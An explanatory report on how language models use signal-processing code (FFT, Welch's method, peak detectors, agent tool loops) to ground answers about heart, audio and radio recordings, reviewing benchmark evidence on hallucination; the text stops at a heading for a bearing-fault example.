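# Language models that call signal-processing code, and whether this reduces hallucination

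## What does it mean to ground a language model's answer in signal-processing code?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time. Signal-processing code is ordinary software that measures recordings of physical quantities, such as by finding the heartbeats in a heart trace or the strongest frequency in a motor's hum. Grounding a model's answer in such code means running the code on the recording, adding its output to the model's input text, and having the model base its claims on that output. Researchers have built systems of this kind for heart traces, audio and recorded radio signals.

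In *Penetrative AI*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the heart rate in an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity). They pasted the trace into the prompt as text, with 360 numbers for five seconds. When the prompt only described the tall spike that marks each beat, GPT-4 was off by 81.84 beats per minute (bpm) on average. When the prompt also gave a three-step procedure for picking out the spikes and one worked example, the error fell to 1.56 bpm.

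A model with tools can answer the same question without reading the 360 numbers. It calls a peak detector, which might return spikes at 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8, 3.6 and 4.4 seconds. These beats are 0.8 seconds apart, and 60 divided by 0.8 is 75, so the model answers 75 bpm. Anyone can check the answer by running the detector again.

Signal-processing code gives a number a known origin, but it does not guarantee a more accurate one. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, five classical peak detectors, running without a language model, erred by 3.60 to 9.24 bpm on five-second windows, which is worse than GPT-4 with its best prompt. On 30-second windows, the detectors' errors dropped to between 0.37 and 1.64 bpm, while GPT-4 failed to produce any peaks more often as the window grew. Ten seconds of ECG already took up about 5,100 tokens. *An LLM-Powered Agent for Physiological Data Analysis* (Feli,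 Azimi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that raw numbers in prompts exceed token limits and raise costs.

### Signals, frequencies and peaks

A signal here is a sequence of measurements of a physical quantity over time, written x[0], x[1], ..., x[N−1]. The sampling rate, f_s, is the number of measurements per second. In the *Multi-site PPG* recordings of volunteers going about their day (Shao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an optical pulse sensor takes 100 measurements per second and a reference chest strap takes 130, so eight seconds yield 800 numbers from the sensor and 1,040 from the strap. Frequency is the number of repetitions per second, measured in hertz (Hz), so a heart that beats 75 times a minute has a frequency of 1.25 Hz.

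The discrete Fourier transform shows how strongly each frequency is present:

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

For each k, the formula multiplies the signal by a wave that completes k cycles over the recording and adds up the products. The sum is large when the signal contains a rhythm at that frequency and close to zero otherwise. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) computes the same numbers with far less arithmetic and is used to find which rhythms a signal contains.

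Each k, or frequency bin, represents the frequency k·f_s/N, so neighbouring bins are f_s/N apart, which is one divided by the recording's length in seconds. This spacing limits how precisely one can read a frequency directly from the bins. For a five-second ECG it is 0.2 Hz, or 12 bpm; for thirty seconds it is 2 bpm. Faster sampling does not narrow it. Counting beats has a similar limit, since missing one beat in five seconds changes the estimated rate by 12 bpm. This may partly explain why the classical detectors did so poorly on short windows.

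The power spectrum is the squared size of each term, P[k] = |X[k]|², and its commonest use is to pick out the dominant rhythm. *Timesynth* (2026), a framework for evaluating models of health signals, takes the bin k* with the most power, leaving out k = 0 (the signal's average level), and then fits a parabola through that bin and its two neighbours. If b is the power in the strongest bin, a the power in the bin just below it and c the power in the bin just above, the refined frequency is

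$$\hat f = \frac{f_s}{N}\left(k^* + \frac{a - c}{2\,(a - 2b + c)}\right)$$

Suppose a heart beats at 78 bpm during an eight-second recording. Its frequency falls at bin 10.4, but the strongest whole bin is 10, which corresponds to 75 bpm. The parabola moves the estimate part of the way back toward 78 bpm. The procedure in *Timesynth* also treats the frequency as unreliable if the strongest bin holds less than a tenth of the total power, because no single rhythm dominates.

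The spectrum of one noisy recording is ragged, and another recording of the same source can look quite different. Welch's method steadies it. The code cuts the signal into M overlapping segments, fades each one out at its edges, computes a spectrum for each and averages them:

$$\hat P[k] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |X_m[k]|^2$$

Averaging the spectra of short segments gives a low-variance estimate on noisy data. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), which studies whether models' scores vary with the time of day or day of the week, uses the method for this reason. Shorter segments have wider frequency bins, however, so the resolution is lower. *PhysAgent* (2026), a system that estimates heart rate remotely from video, uses segments of about four seconds, which puts its bins 15 bpm apart. That is too coarse for reading off a heart rate, but good enough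 for scoring how sharply the power between 0.7 and 3.5 Hz (42 to 210 bpm) is concentrated in one peak, which is how the system uses it.

Peak detection searches the trace itself for local maxima that meet stated criteria, such as a minimum height or a minimum distance from the last peak, and is used to time individual events. The standard method for ECGs is the Pan–Tompkins algorithm. *Peak-Detector* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps: keeping only a band of frequencies, taking the slope, squaring it, and averaging over a sliding window. Each beat then shows up as one clear hump. The heart rate in beats per minute is 60 divided by the mean gap between beats in seconds. A list of beat times also keeps information that an average rate loses, such as whether the gaps are even.

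### What a tool call delivers, and what "deterministic" promises

A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named function, or a piece of code, with given arguments. *TS-Agent* (Liu, Fons and colleagues, 2025) represents a call as a tool t and its arguments α. Running the call on the raw signal X gives an observation o = t(X; α), which the system stores in an evidence log. For a peak detector, the arguments might be the channel, start and end times, and sampling rate. The observation, or tool return, might be a list of beat times. The model reads the return and either answers or makes another call.

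Most of these tools are deterministic: they return the same output for the same input and settings. A reader can therefore repeat the call and compare the result with what the model wrote, but the output can still be wrong. Shao and colleagues ran one FFT-based heart-rate method on eight-second windows from four devices. Its average error was 2.67 bpm on an earring, 11.93 on a ring, 19.19 on a watch and 22.46 on a necklace. The code was the same for all four, but the signals differed because body sites vary in blood flow and movement. Even the study's reference values came from a deterministic tool, the Pan–Tompkins algorithm, which was run on the chest-strap ECG. The team first discarded roughly 16% of the windows, mostly because the ECG was poor.

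Determinism also doesn't ensure that the model passes the correct arguments. If a model requests an analysis of the chest-strap trace, which has 130 samples per second, but gives the sampling rate as 100, every frequency shrinks by the same factor, and the code returns 58 bpm every time for a heart rate of 75.

### Three ways of putting measurements in front of a model

Systems differ in who decides what to measure. With precomputed evidence, the choice is fixed in a script, which makes the measurements before the question is asked and places them in the prompt. The model calls no code. Li and colleagues do this with heart signals. Their script lists every local high and low point with a timestamp, deliberately including many that aren't heartbeats, and a fine-tuned language model selects the real heartbeats from the list. The list is 87% shorter than the signal for ECG and 97% shorter for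 optical pulse traces. Because the script runs before the question is asked, precomputed evidence can lack the measurement needed to answer it. For example, average heart rate alone doesn't show whether beats are irregular.

A fixed set of tools lets the model choose among functions that engineers have written and, ideally, tested. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has 29 tools, 13 for analysing raw signals and the rest for jobs such as looking up records and past alerts. *Cardiologent* (2026), a system for assessing arrhythmias, gives its ECG agent seven, including one that measures the width of each beat and one that looks for the small wave before it. A proposed diagnosis must then agree with the tools' results. This approach fails when the right tool is missing. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the largest group of errors came from questions about stress, for which the set had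 physiological measurements but no function that inferred stress from them. Liu and colleagues partly address this limit by letting their agent combine existing tools into a new one when the library lacks the right one.

With free-form code, the model writes its own analysis instead of choosing from a fixed set of tools. In *SleuthVLM* (2026), a system that answers questions about video, the model selects a stretch of the soundtrack and writes Python with access to the samples, the sampling rate and the standard numerical libraries. In *HEARTS*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) test sixteen models this way on 110 health-signal tasks, with few packages available so that the results depend more on the model than on its tools. Each finished script may be deterministic, but the model may write a different one the next time, and nobody has tested the script before it runs.

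The boundaries between approaches are loose in practice. *SignalLLM* (Ke, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats model-written Python or MATLAB as one option among several, alongside plain prompting and reading plots. *EMRB* (2026), a benchmark of raw radio signals, combines a deterministic script with model-written code. The script estimates the background noise with Welch's method, marks each frequency region at least 6 decibels above it (about four times the power), and gives the model a map of those regions. The model can then write any code. Without the map, models spent their early turns on the same broad sweeps for every problem. The script doesn't identify the signals it finds, because a wrong guess at that stage would misdirect the later analysis.

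Zhu and colleagues compared all three arrangements on a single language model, using questions about the present moment such as "What is my current heart rate?" The model answered 86.0% correctly with the menu, at best 49.9% with precomputed summaries, and 20.2% as a code-writing agent. This is weak evidence about the arrangements themselves because, as the team cautions, the systems also differed in their tools and in the evidence they received. When the researchers replaced the model's choice of tools with a random draw, the menu system still scored 70.1%, so a good part of its lead probably came from having those particular tools.

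### Correct is one question, grounded is another

Here, a hallucination is a claim presented as fact that neither the input, nor a tool return, nor established knowledge supports. A claim is grounded if a reader can trace it to the input or to a specific tool return that supports it. Both definitions concern whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination in audio models on the same principle. It criticizes benchmarks that score only the final answer, because a response can get the answer right and still include invented details, and because these benchmarks penalize a model for admitting that it cannot tell.

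"Hallucination" has been defined in other ways, so older hallucination rates can be misleading. Xu and colleagues counted a hallucination only when a model failed to produce any heartbeat locations. By that measure, GPT-4 hallucinated in 0% of cases with a prompt that gave a heart-rate error of 81.84 bpm.

Suppose the true heart rate in a trace is 75 bpm. Correctness and grounding can then combine in four ways:

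| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The detector returns 75 and the model reports 75. | The model runs nothing, writes "75 bpm" because that is a common resting rate, and happens to be right. |
| **Wrong** | The detector counts a second wave in each beat as another beat and returns 150. The model reports 150. | The detector returns 75 and the model reports 92. |

The model that reports 150 has made an error without hallucinating, and a better detector would fix it. The lucky guess of 75 is a hallucination, even though an accuracy score counts it as correct. A better detector would not prevent the hallucination, because the model guessed without running the detector.

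*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Chung et al., 2026) offers one measure of how often models give right answers without evidence behind them. A model first answers whether an ECG shows a given condition. It must then choose the relevant criterion, say whether the finding is present, point to where it appears, select the range its measurement falls in, and decide whether the diagnosis follows. On one of the two datasets, the model with the best initial accuracy got 85.86% of the opening yes-or-no questions right but completed the whole chain in only 6.42% of cases. The gap somewhat overstates the problem. Half the cases for each condition were positive, so guessing would earn about 50% on the opening question, and a single mistake ends the chain, a rule Chung and colleagues consider possibly too strict. The models also worked from the signal or a picture of it and ran no code. Even so, a model that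 could see the evidence for its diagnoses should have completed far more of the chains.

Grounding applies to each claim separately, because an answer can contain both a measurement and an interpretation of it. In one half-second of music, the code in *SleuthVLM* found peaks at 294.0, 440.0 and 146.5 Hz, the strongest at 294.0. That measurement grounds the statement "the strongest peak is at 294 Hz" but not "the note's pitch is 294 Hz", because the three peaks together fit a note at 146.5 Hz with overtones at about two and three times that frequency.

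Most studies of these systems report only whether the final answer was right. Li and colleagues explain that they score final answers in *HEARTS* because they do not consider current methods for judging the intermediate steps, such as asking another language model to grade them, reliable enough. Even when the steps are visible, their structure does not guarantee that they are correct or faithful to the data, as Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, which sorts more than a hundred papers partly by that structure.

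## What goes wrong when a model reads a signal without computing anything?

A language model can read a recording without running code on it if the recording is supplied as a list of numbers, as a plot, or through a learned signal encoder, a trained network that turns the signal into vectors the model reads directly. All three methods rely on a neural network to measure the signal, and they fail in somewhat different ways.

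### Samples as text

A language model processes numbers as tokens rather than as quantities. A tokenizer first splits the digits of each reading into fragments, so 20.88 may become "20", "." and "88". The readings 0.99 and 1.01 are nearly equal as measurements but look quite different as text, so the network must learn that they are close.

Researchers often reformat the numbers in a signal to make them easier for a model to read. Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, rescaled each series and dropped the decimal points, which turned 20.88, 20.20 and 20.48 into 1052, 1017 and 1032. The new numbers are tidier but no longer in the original units. Other ways of writing the series made no meaningful difference to their results.

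Length is a separate problem. *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Seo, Son and colleagues, 2026) writes each sample next to its position, as in "(0, 7.13)", so a record of 1,000 samples takes about 8,100 tokens. At that rate, one second of speech at 16,000 samples per second would take about 130,000 tokens. To find the gap between two peaks, the model must compare values and keep track of positions across all of this text.

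*Peak-Detector*, a system in which a fine-tuned model picks heartbeats from a list of candidate peaks, gives some evidence that shorter input helps. As Li and colleagues thinned the list for one set of body-vibration recordings from 1,000 points to 130, heart-rate errors fell steadily. Thinning also removes noisy peaks that the model might have chosen by mistake, so the shorter input may not fully explain the improvement. The system also writes each position as an invented calendar time, because language models handle dates better than long runs of index numbers.

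### Arithmetic done in text

Suppose a model does try to compute a spectrum by writing out the sums. One Fourier bin needs one multiply-and-add step per sample, so a record of 64 samples needs 64 steps. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all t steps are right with probability p^t. At an assumed accuracy of 99.9% per step:

$$0.999^{64} \approx 0.94 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{4096} \approx 0.017$$

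If a model got each step right 99.9% of the time, with one step per sample and independent errors, it would get every step right about 94% of the time for 64 samples and less than 2% of the time for 4,096. This is only an illustration, since nobody has established the 99.9% figure. A small error in one term may also barely change the sum, so the strongest frequency bin could still come out strongest.

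In real models, errors at different steps are also not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns common words integers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and most models were almost perfect on the first step, but when models had to answer directly, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual steps fell too, and models made more mistakes in later turns when earlier turns had been altered to contain wrong totals.

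Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, and they completed far longer sums. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each model could complete in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. At that rate, it would compute a whole 4,096-sample bin correctly about two times in three.

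That is much better than the illustration suggests, but it covers only one bin of the spectrum. Even the fast Fourier transform needs roughly 49,000 operations to compute the full spectrum of 4,096 samples, and at the same accuracy a model would have less than a 1% chance of getting them all right. Each step is also harder, because the model has to multiply decimals by sines and cosines instead of adding two-digit integers. Newer models will probably get further, but a laptop does the whole calculation in well under a millisecond.

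*LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles solved without tools, describes the same pattern. The plan is often trivial or given in advance, and the run fails because errors in simple steps compound. Larger models make fewer errors per step, but that alone does not stop them from compounding.

### Can a model find a frequency in the numbers?

A model can find the period of a clean wave without computing a Fourier transform, by subtracting the positions of two neighbouring peaks. Seo and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model that reads text and images, can recover a frequency by any method.

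Three tests each used 200 synthetic signals. In the first, the signal was a single sine wave with a little noise. It was 128, 256 or 512 samples long, with a period of 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 48 or 64 samples, and the model had to give the period to within 10%. In the second, the signal mixed two to four waves, and the score was the share of their periods that the model found. In the third, a stretch of 20 to 80 samples had a different frequency from the rest, and the model had to determine whether the signal contained such a change.

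The model received each signal in five forms. Two of them added a summary that a script had computed with an FFT, either over the whole record or over overlapping windows of 64 samples.

| Input | One wave (%) | Several waves (%) | Local change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered samples as text | 24.5 | 24.7 | 11.5 |
| Text and a plot | 23.5 | 18.1 | 80.5 |
| Text with the main rhythm subtracted | 14.5 | 34.6 | 88.0 |
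| Text and a whole-record FFT summary | 95.5 | 91.9 | 8.5 |
| Text and windowed FFT summaries | 52.0 | 43.0 | 90.5 |

In the single-wave test, subtracting the main rhythm removes the wave the model is looking for and leaves mostly noise. The model scored 14.5% on this subtracted text, about what it would get by guessing among the seven possible periods. When given the complete wave as text, it scored 24.5%, only ten points higher.

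The summary states the dominant period, so the model only had to copy it, and the 95.5% does not show that the summary made the model better at analysing waves. Some of the remaining misses may come from the script rather than the model. A wave with a period of 48 fits 2.67 times into 128 samples, and the nearest whole frequency bin corresponds to a period of 42.7, which is 11% off. This is one of the 21 combinations of length and period, so it would make up 4.8% of cases if the combinations were equally common, which is close to the 4.5% the model missed.

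The whole-record summary was useless for finding a local change because a spectrum of the full record does not show when each frequency occurs. The windowed summaries do, and with them the score rose to 90.5%. The plot alone reached 80.5%, so a picture can show that a rhythm changes even when the model cannot read the period from it. These detection scores need some caution because every signal in the third test contained a change, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The test therefore could not measure how often the model would have reported a change that wasn't there.

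### What the summaries add in anomaly detection

Seo and colleagues then gave models the more realistic task of marking the abnormal stretches in 1,000-sample records. The baseline input was a plot and the numbered samples with the main recurring pattern subtracted. The new input added both kinds of FFT summary. Precision is the share of marked samples that are abnormal, recall is the share of abnormal samples that the model marks, and F1 combines the two into one score.

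| Model | Precision, without → with summaries | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 (76B) | 30.00 → 36.99 | 59.35 → 72.28 | 34.66 → 42.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.95 → 77.93 | 69.78 → 77.20 | 67.56 → 73.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.88 → 78.48 | 76.44 → 84.72 | 76.62 → 77.97 |
| GPT-4o | 76.94 → 72.30 | 68.42 → 75.75 | 70.04 → 70.20 |

All four models found more of the abnormal samples, but Gemini and GPT-4o also marked more normal samples as abnormal. GPT-4o's F1 barely changed, and in a repeated comparison the 95% confidence interval for its gain was −0.19 to 2.45, so there may have been no gain. Without the plot, precision fell for three of the four models. A score that gives credit for near misses rose clearly for every model, from 80.11 to 87.35 for GPT-4o. The summaries seem to have helped the models find the approximate location of anomalies more than their exact boundaries.

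The benefit also depended on the kind of anomaly. For Qwen, F1 rose from 71.51 to 86.67 on shifts in trend and from 33.98 to 40.89 on changes in frequency. The frequency score is still poor, even though the summaries measure frequency. For isolated spikes, the plain numbered samples did better (88.13) than the processed samples with summaries (83.30), because a spike is already obvious in the values.

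In one follow-up experiment with the summaries, the researchers kept the same measurements but removed the structure that separated whole-record values from windowed ones. Gemini's F1 fell to 66.24, below the 75.84 it achieved with no frequency measurements. Correct measurements can apparently worsen results if the model cannot identify what they describe.

In the second, Qwen received FFT summaries from a different record. Its F1 was 70.57, compared with 73.70 with the correct summaries and 67.14 with none. The drop from 73.70 is a sign, as Seo and colleagues argue, that the model uses the specific measurements. But about half of the gain remained when the measurements came from another signal. That half cannot have come from information about the signal in question, and may have come from a prompt that drew attention to rhythm. An improvement in accuracy after adding measurements therefore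 doesn't prove that the answers are based on them.

### Right answers without the data

A model can also answer a question about a signal without using the signal. Merrill and colleagues documented this in 2024 with models that are now old. They had GPT-4 invent thousands of scenarios, such as a coffee shop's sales over a day, and write code to generate a matching series for each. GPT-4 then wrote multiple-choice questions about what would happen if something in the scenario changed.

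The models scored between 78% and 92% on these questions. When the researchers removed the series from the prompt and left only a short description, the scores stayed almost the same, because the models could answer from general knowledge of how coffee shops usually work. GPT-4 got 92.3% with the data and 92.6% without it.

The team next tested models on questions about the differences between two series, after discarding every question that GPT-3.5 could answer without seeing either. Most models dropped to about 25%, the level of random guessing, while people scored 67.0%. GPT-4 got 52.7%, but it had written the questions and got 51.3% without the data. After the researchers made the wrong options in 144 of the questions more similar to the right one, GPT-4 fell to 28.4% both with and without the series, while people scored 61.7%.

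These numbers are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the control is still useful. If accuracy stays the same when the signal is missing, it doesn't measure whether the model read the signal. Answers that don't depend on the signal are not always hallucinations, since general knowledge can support a claim about coffee shops in general, though not one about what happened in this particular recording.

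### Learned encoders and heart readings

A learned signal encoder avoids the problems with digits and tokens. Han, Beyan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large language models in medical time series analysis* that such systems typically cut the signal into short patches or similar units and map each one to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the network. The language model takes these embeddings as input along with the words of the question. Training can tune the encoder to features that matter, such as the shape of a heartbeat.

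*ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a system of this kind with general-purpose and medical models on 2,381 ECGs. The system, also called ECG-R1, connects an ECG encoder and an image encoder to an eight-billion-parameter language model. It scored 80.29 for diagnostic accuracy. The best model without ECG-specific training, GPT-5.1, scored 31.48, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.40. No general medical model reached 30.

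The weaker models wrote reports that looked complete and covered the expected items, such as the intervals between beats, in proper clinical language, but the contents were often wrong. Jin and colleagues conclude that severe hallucination is pervasive in ECG interpretation. GPT-5.1 scored 1.92, far below ECG-R1's 5.81, on whether a report cites valid evidence from particular leads (the separate views of the heart in an ECG).

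The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 graded these reports and had also written the reports ECG-R1 was trained on, so it may have given higher scores to a familiar style. But four cardiologists also reviewed reports on 100 cases, and for freedom from medical errors they gave ECG-R1 an average of 4.34 out of 5, against 2.83 for GPT-5.1. The grader's bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

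ECG-R1's training relied heavily on signal-processing code, but the model runs none when it reads a new trace. For the training data, a deterministic program measured heart rate, wave heights and intervals in each lead, and DeepSeek turned those measurements into 30,000 worked interpretations, following the steps in an ECG textbook. A later stage of training rewarded the model for including key findings from these interpretations. If ECG-R1 reports a long interval on a new trace, the claim may well be right, but the model has predicted the number, not measured it. A reader who doubts it has to measure the trace, because there is no tool output to check.

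### Learned encoders and sound

Audio models show the same mix of ability and fabrication. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them with 5,720 questions about speech, everyday sounds and music. Some questions are about quantities that can be calculated with a formula, and others are about what a sound is.

Accuracy on questions about quantities varied widely. None of the eleven models tested on speech scored above 50.22%, about chance, when asked which of two instances of a spoken word was louder. Once the words are located, software can answer this by comparing their average power. But four models scored above 92% on loudness with everyday sounds: Qwen2-Audio (95.78%), Audio Flamingo 3 (95.25%), MiMo-Audio (93.00%) and Qwen2.5-Omni (92.77%). Counting the kinds of sound in a music clip was also hard. GPT-4o-Audio scored 21.33% on one set of drum recordings and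 14.67% on another, while the best model, MiMo-Audio, scored 69.33% and 67.33%.

A model can score well at confirming sounds even if it ignores the recording. Kimi-Audio correctly confirmed that a sound was present 93.61% of the time, but when asked about a randomly chosen sound that was not in the clip, it was right only 6.40% of the time. The two figures add up to about 100%, as expected from a model that says "yes" to about 94% of such questions whatever the recording contains. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 87.97% and 98.17% on the same two tests, so it must have been using the audio.

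Zhao and colleagues treat wrong answers and unjustified refusals as signs of hallucination. This report doesn't count refusals as hallucinations, because a refusal asserts nothing about the recording. Soi and colleagues compared this kind of scoring with human judgment on 1,000 responses to *HalluAudio* questions and found that it gave substantially higher hallucination rates. It can count an answer as a hallucination when the answer is supported but incomplete. The *HalluAudio* figures are therefore better read as measures of accuracy than of hallucination.

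Their own benchmark, *MISHAP-Bench*, has 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips. Many of the questions contain a false premise, for example by asking how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. Ten models made unsupported claims in 36.1% to 74.8% of their answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest commercial model in the test, did so in 36.5%. Because the questions were designed to provoke hallucination, these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

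Hallucination rates varied widely with the type of audio. On questions about what is in the clip, Gemini hallucinated in 9.5% of answers about speech, 62.6% about everyday sounds and 73.6% about music. Every model was above 50% for both sounds and music. Soi and colleagues suggest that speech is easier because the words contradict a false premise, while other sounds require the model to interpret the acoustics.

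One method tried for reducing hallucination also computes, at each token, what the model would write without the audio, and then lowers the scores of the tokens that version favours. This reduced the overall hallucination rate of all eight models it was tried on. Kimi-Audio's rate fell from 50.5% to 32.8%, though Qwen2.5-Omni's barely changed, from 36.1% to 35.9%. Like the coffee-shop questions, this suggests that at least some of the inventions came from what usually follows such a question, not from mishearing the clip.

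### Where no formula defines the target

Encoders can still suit some tasks, such as identifying what made a sound. Code can measure the strongest frequency in a recording because "strongest frequency" has an exact definition, but "doorbell" and "violin" have no comparable formula. Two instruments can play the same note equally loudly, and two doorbells can sound quite different. People identify sounds from many cues at once, including overtones and how quickly the sound fades. Someone could write rules for such cues, but networks can learn them from labelled examples. Qwen2.5-Omni's results on present and absent sounds show that this can work.

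Some targets that appear to have a formula are in between. A heartbeat in a clean ECG is a tall, narrow spike that a few fixed steps can pick out. In a ballistocardiogram, a recording of the small body movements caused by each heartbeat, the relevant peak is one of several in a group, and its shape varies. Li and colleagues compared *Peak-Detector* with hand-written algorithms and with smaller neural networks trained to find peaks. Their average heart-rate errors, in beats per minute, include the following:

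| Recording | Hand-written algorithm | *Peak-Detector* | Best specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG (MIT-BIH) | 1.06 (Pan–Tompkins) | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Body movement (Kansas) | 2.91 (Pino) | 2.39 | 2.71 |
| Body movement, irregular rhythms | 2.71 (Pino) | 1.43 | 3.34 |
| Body vibration, intensive care | 13.67 (Pino) | 8.17 | 8.43 |

Comparing *Peak-Detector* with Pan–Tompkins on the three vibration datasets would be unfair, because Pan–Tompkins was designed for ECGs and its errors on those datasets were between 27 and 31 bpm. Pino's method, which was made for body-movement signals, is a stronger baseline. *Peak-Detector*'s advantage over it is modest on the first vibration dataset and larger on the other two. Its lead over the best specialised network was not statistically significant on any of the three, and on the clean ECGs the specialised network was clearly better.

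*Peak-Detector* also reads its script's list of candidate peaks instead of the raw signal. That list contained at least 99.56% of the true peaks in every dataset. When Li and colleagues gave the same list to simpler classifiers, these did about as well on smooth optical pulse traces but fell well behind on ECGs and body movements, where the right choice depends on the surrounding peaks. The script supplies the time of each peak, which a reader can check against the signal, but the trained model classifies the peak as a heartbeat.

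## How does a model run an analysis through tool calls, step by step?

A language model that measures a signal by calling code works in a loop. It states what it is trying to find out, makes a tool call, reads the output, and identifies what is still missing before it calls again or answers. The samples never have to enter the prompt, so the problems with digits and long inputs mostly disappear, but the result still depends on many decisions the model makes.

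### The loop in TS-Agent

Liu and colleagues write out each step of their system, TS-Agent, as a formula. The agent receives a question q and a recording X with d channels and T measurements in each. At step k, the model has three things to go on: the question, the trace τ of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the evidence log L, which holds everything the tools have returned so far. From these it writes a thought θ, a sentence or two in plain English that sets a sub-goal:

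$$\theta_k = f_{\text{LLM}}(q,\ \tau_{1:k-1},\ \mathcal{L}_{k-1})$$

The model then calls a tool t with arguments α, and the system adds the observation o to the log:

$$o_k = t_k(X;\ \alpha_k) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_k = \mathcal{L}_{k-1} \cup \{o_k\}$$

The recording X appears only in the formula for the tool. The model never reads the signal itself, so all its information about this recording comes from observations. The loop ends when the model judges that it has enough evidence or declares the question undecidable.

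TS-Agent has 30 ready-made tools in six classes:

| Class | What the tools do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize | Compute statistics of a series or part of it | `autocorr(name, lag)`: how closely the series matches a copy of itself shifted by `lag` |
| Extract | Cut out, split or rescale part of the data | `segment_series(name, k)`: k equal pieces |
| Query | Look up particular values or times | `threshold_crossings(name, threshold, direction)` |
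| Detect | Label patterns | `anomaly_classifier(name, threshold)` |
| Predict | Forecast later values | `forecast_series(name, horizon, method)` |
| Relate | Compare two series | `cross_correlation(name1, name2, max_lag)` |

None of the 30 tools is a Fourier transform or a frequency filter. The closest is a seasonality detector, which estimates a period. If the agent needs a more specialised tool, it can describe it in words and have it generated.

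In one published run, the agent recovered from a poor start. It was given a month of hourly output from each of two solar panels and was asked which weeks had been cloudy. The agent first treated clouds as anomalies and passed both panels' data to the anomaly detector at once. The detector takes one series at a time, so it returned an error. On the second attempt, the detector found no anomalies for the first panel and one for the second, at point 388.

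At one reading per hour, point 388 falls in the third week. The detector finds isolated odd points, while a cloudy spell lowers output for days. The agent then split each month into four parts and compared their average output. It answered that the second week was cloudy for the first panel, and the second and fourth weeks were cloudy for the second panel. If the agent had stopped at the anomaly detector, it could have named the third week and cited a real tool result as evidence.

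The suggestion to split the month came from the critic, which is the same language model with a different prompt. After each call, the critic checks whether the tool suits the sub-goal, whether the output is plausible given the earlier evidence, and whether the log contains enough to answer the question. Because the same model does both jobs, the critic may well miss a mistake for the same reason the model made it.

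When the agent proposes an answer, a final gate compares the log with a list of facts that the question requires. Liu and colleagues call this list R and build it from keywords in the question. For "In which part of the time series does the anomaly occur?", it contains two items: whether there is an anomaly, and whether it lies at the beginning, middle or end. If C is the set of required facts that the log supports after step k, the gap is

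$$G_k = R \setminus C_k$$

or everything in R that is not yet in C. The gate accepts an answer only if the gap is empty, the log has no unresolved contradictions, and the answer has the right format. Otherwise it sends back reasons, such as "missing trend_direction", and the loop continues. If the agent runs out of steps, it reports a failure along with the unresolved reasons.

Liu and colleagues also tested the agent with each of these parts removed in turn. Without the critic, it took more steps and was less accurate, especially on harder questions. Removing the gate also lowered accuracy, but the agent took far fewer steps, which suggests it was stopping too early. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, which was small even when it was released, so a current model may gain less from either part.

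### Planning before measuring, and committing before looking

SignalLLM, by Ke and colleagues, makes more of its decisions before the first measurement. It searches the web for background on the task, splits the request into subtasks and puts them in order. It then drafts a solution for each subtask. It does no further searching for simple subtasks, searches once for moderately hard ones, and searches repeatedly for the hardest, using each intermediate answer to guide the next search.

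In SignalLLM, a refinement agent compares each draft with a stored list of other solvers and their strengths and weaknesses, then picks a solver. The list includes the prompts, code and plots mentioned earlier, as well as pretrained neural networks that the system adapts to the task. Unlike TS-Agent, which chooses among measurements, SignalLLM also chooses whether to rely on a measurement at all.

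In one test, SignalLLM had to distinguish radar echoes of a target from echoes of the sea, given one example of each. Code computed three features of each signal, including how widely its power was spread over frequency. SignalLLM then plotted the features, and GPT-4o classified each signal from the plots. A reader can recompute the features, but GPT-4o's classification is harder to trace than a number from a detector.

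In another test, the model proposed settings for three radar features, and code ran a classifier with those settings and returned a score. The model read all the earlier settings and scores before proposing more, up to a limit of 100 trials. A conventional search algorithm made the proposals in alternate rounds because the model's were unstable. A bad proposal did little harm because it received a low score. Someone analysing a new recording rarely has such a score, because computing one requires knowing the right answers.

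Ke and colleagues caution that their tasks cover only a narrow part of signal processing and that SignalLLM does not yet perform consistently well on difficult tasks.

For diagnosing machine faults, *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) gives fixed software more control over each round. The model first declares which of 48 signal properties are still unresolved. The software, called the host, then offers suitable tools from a set of 25. The model must commit to a batch of tools that covers every property it declared before the host runs them and shows the results. This prevents the model from skipping the rest of the batch after one favorable result. The model can still declare the wrong properties, and the batch will then measure things that don't matter.

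### A worked example: a damaged bearing

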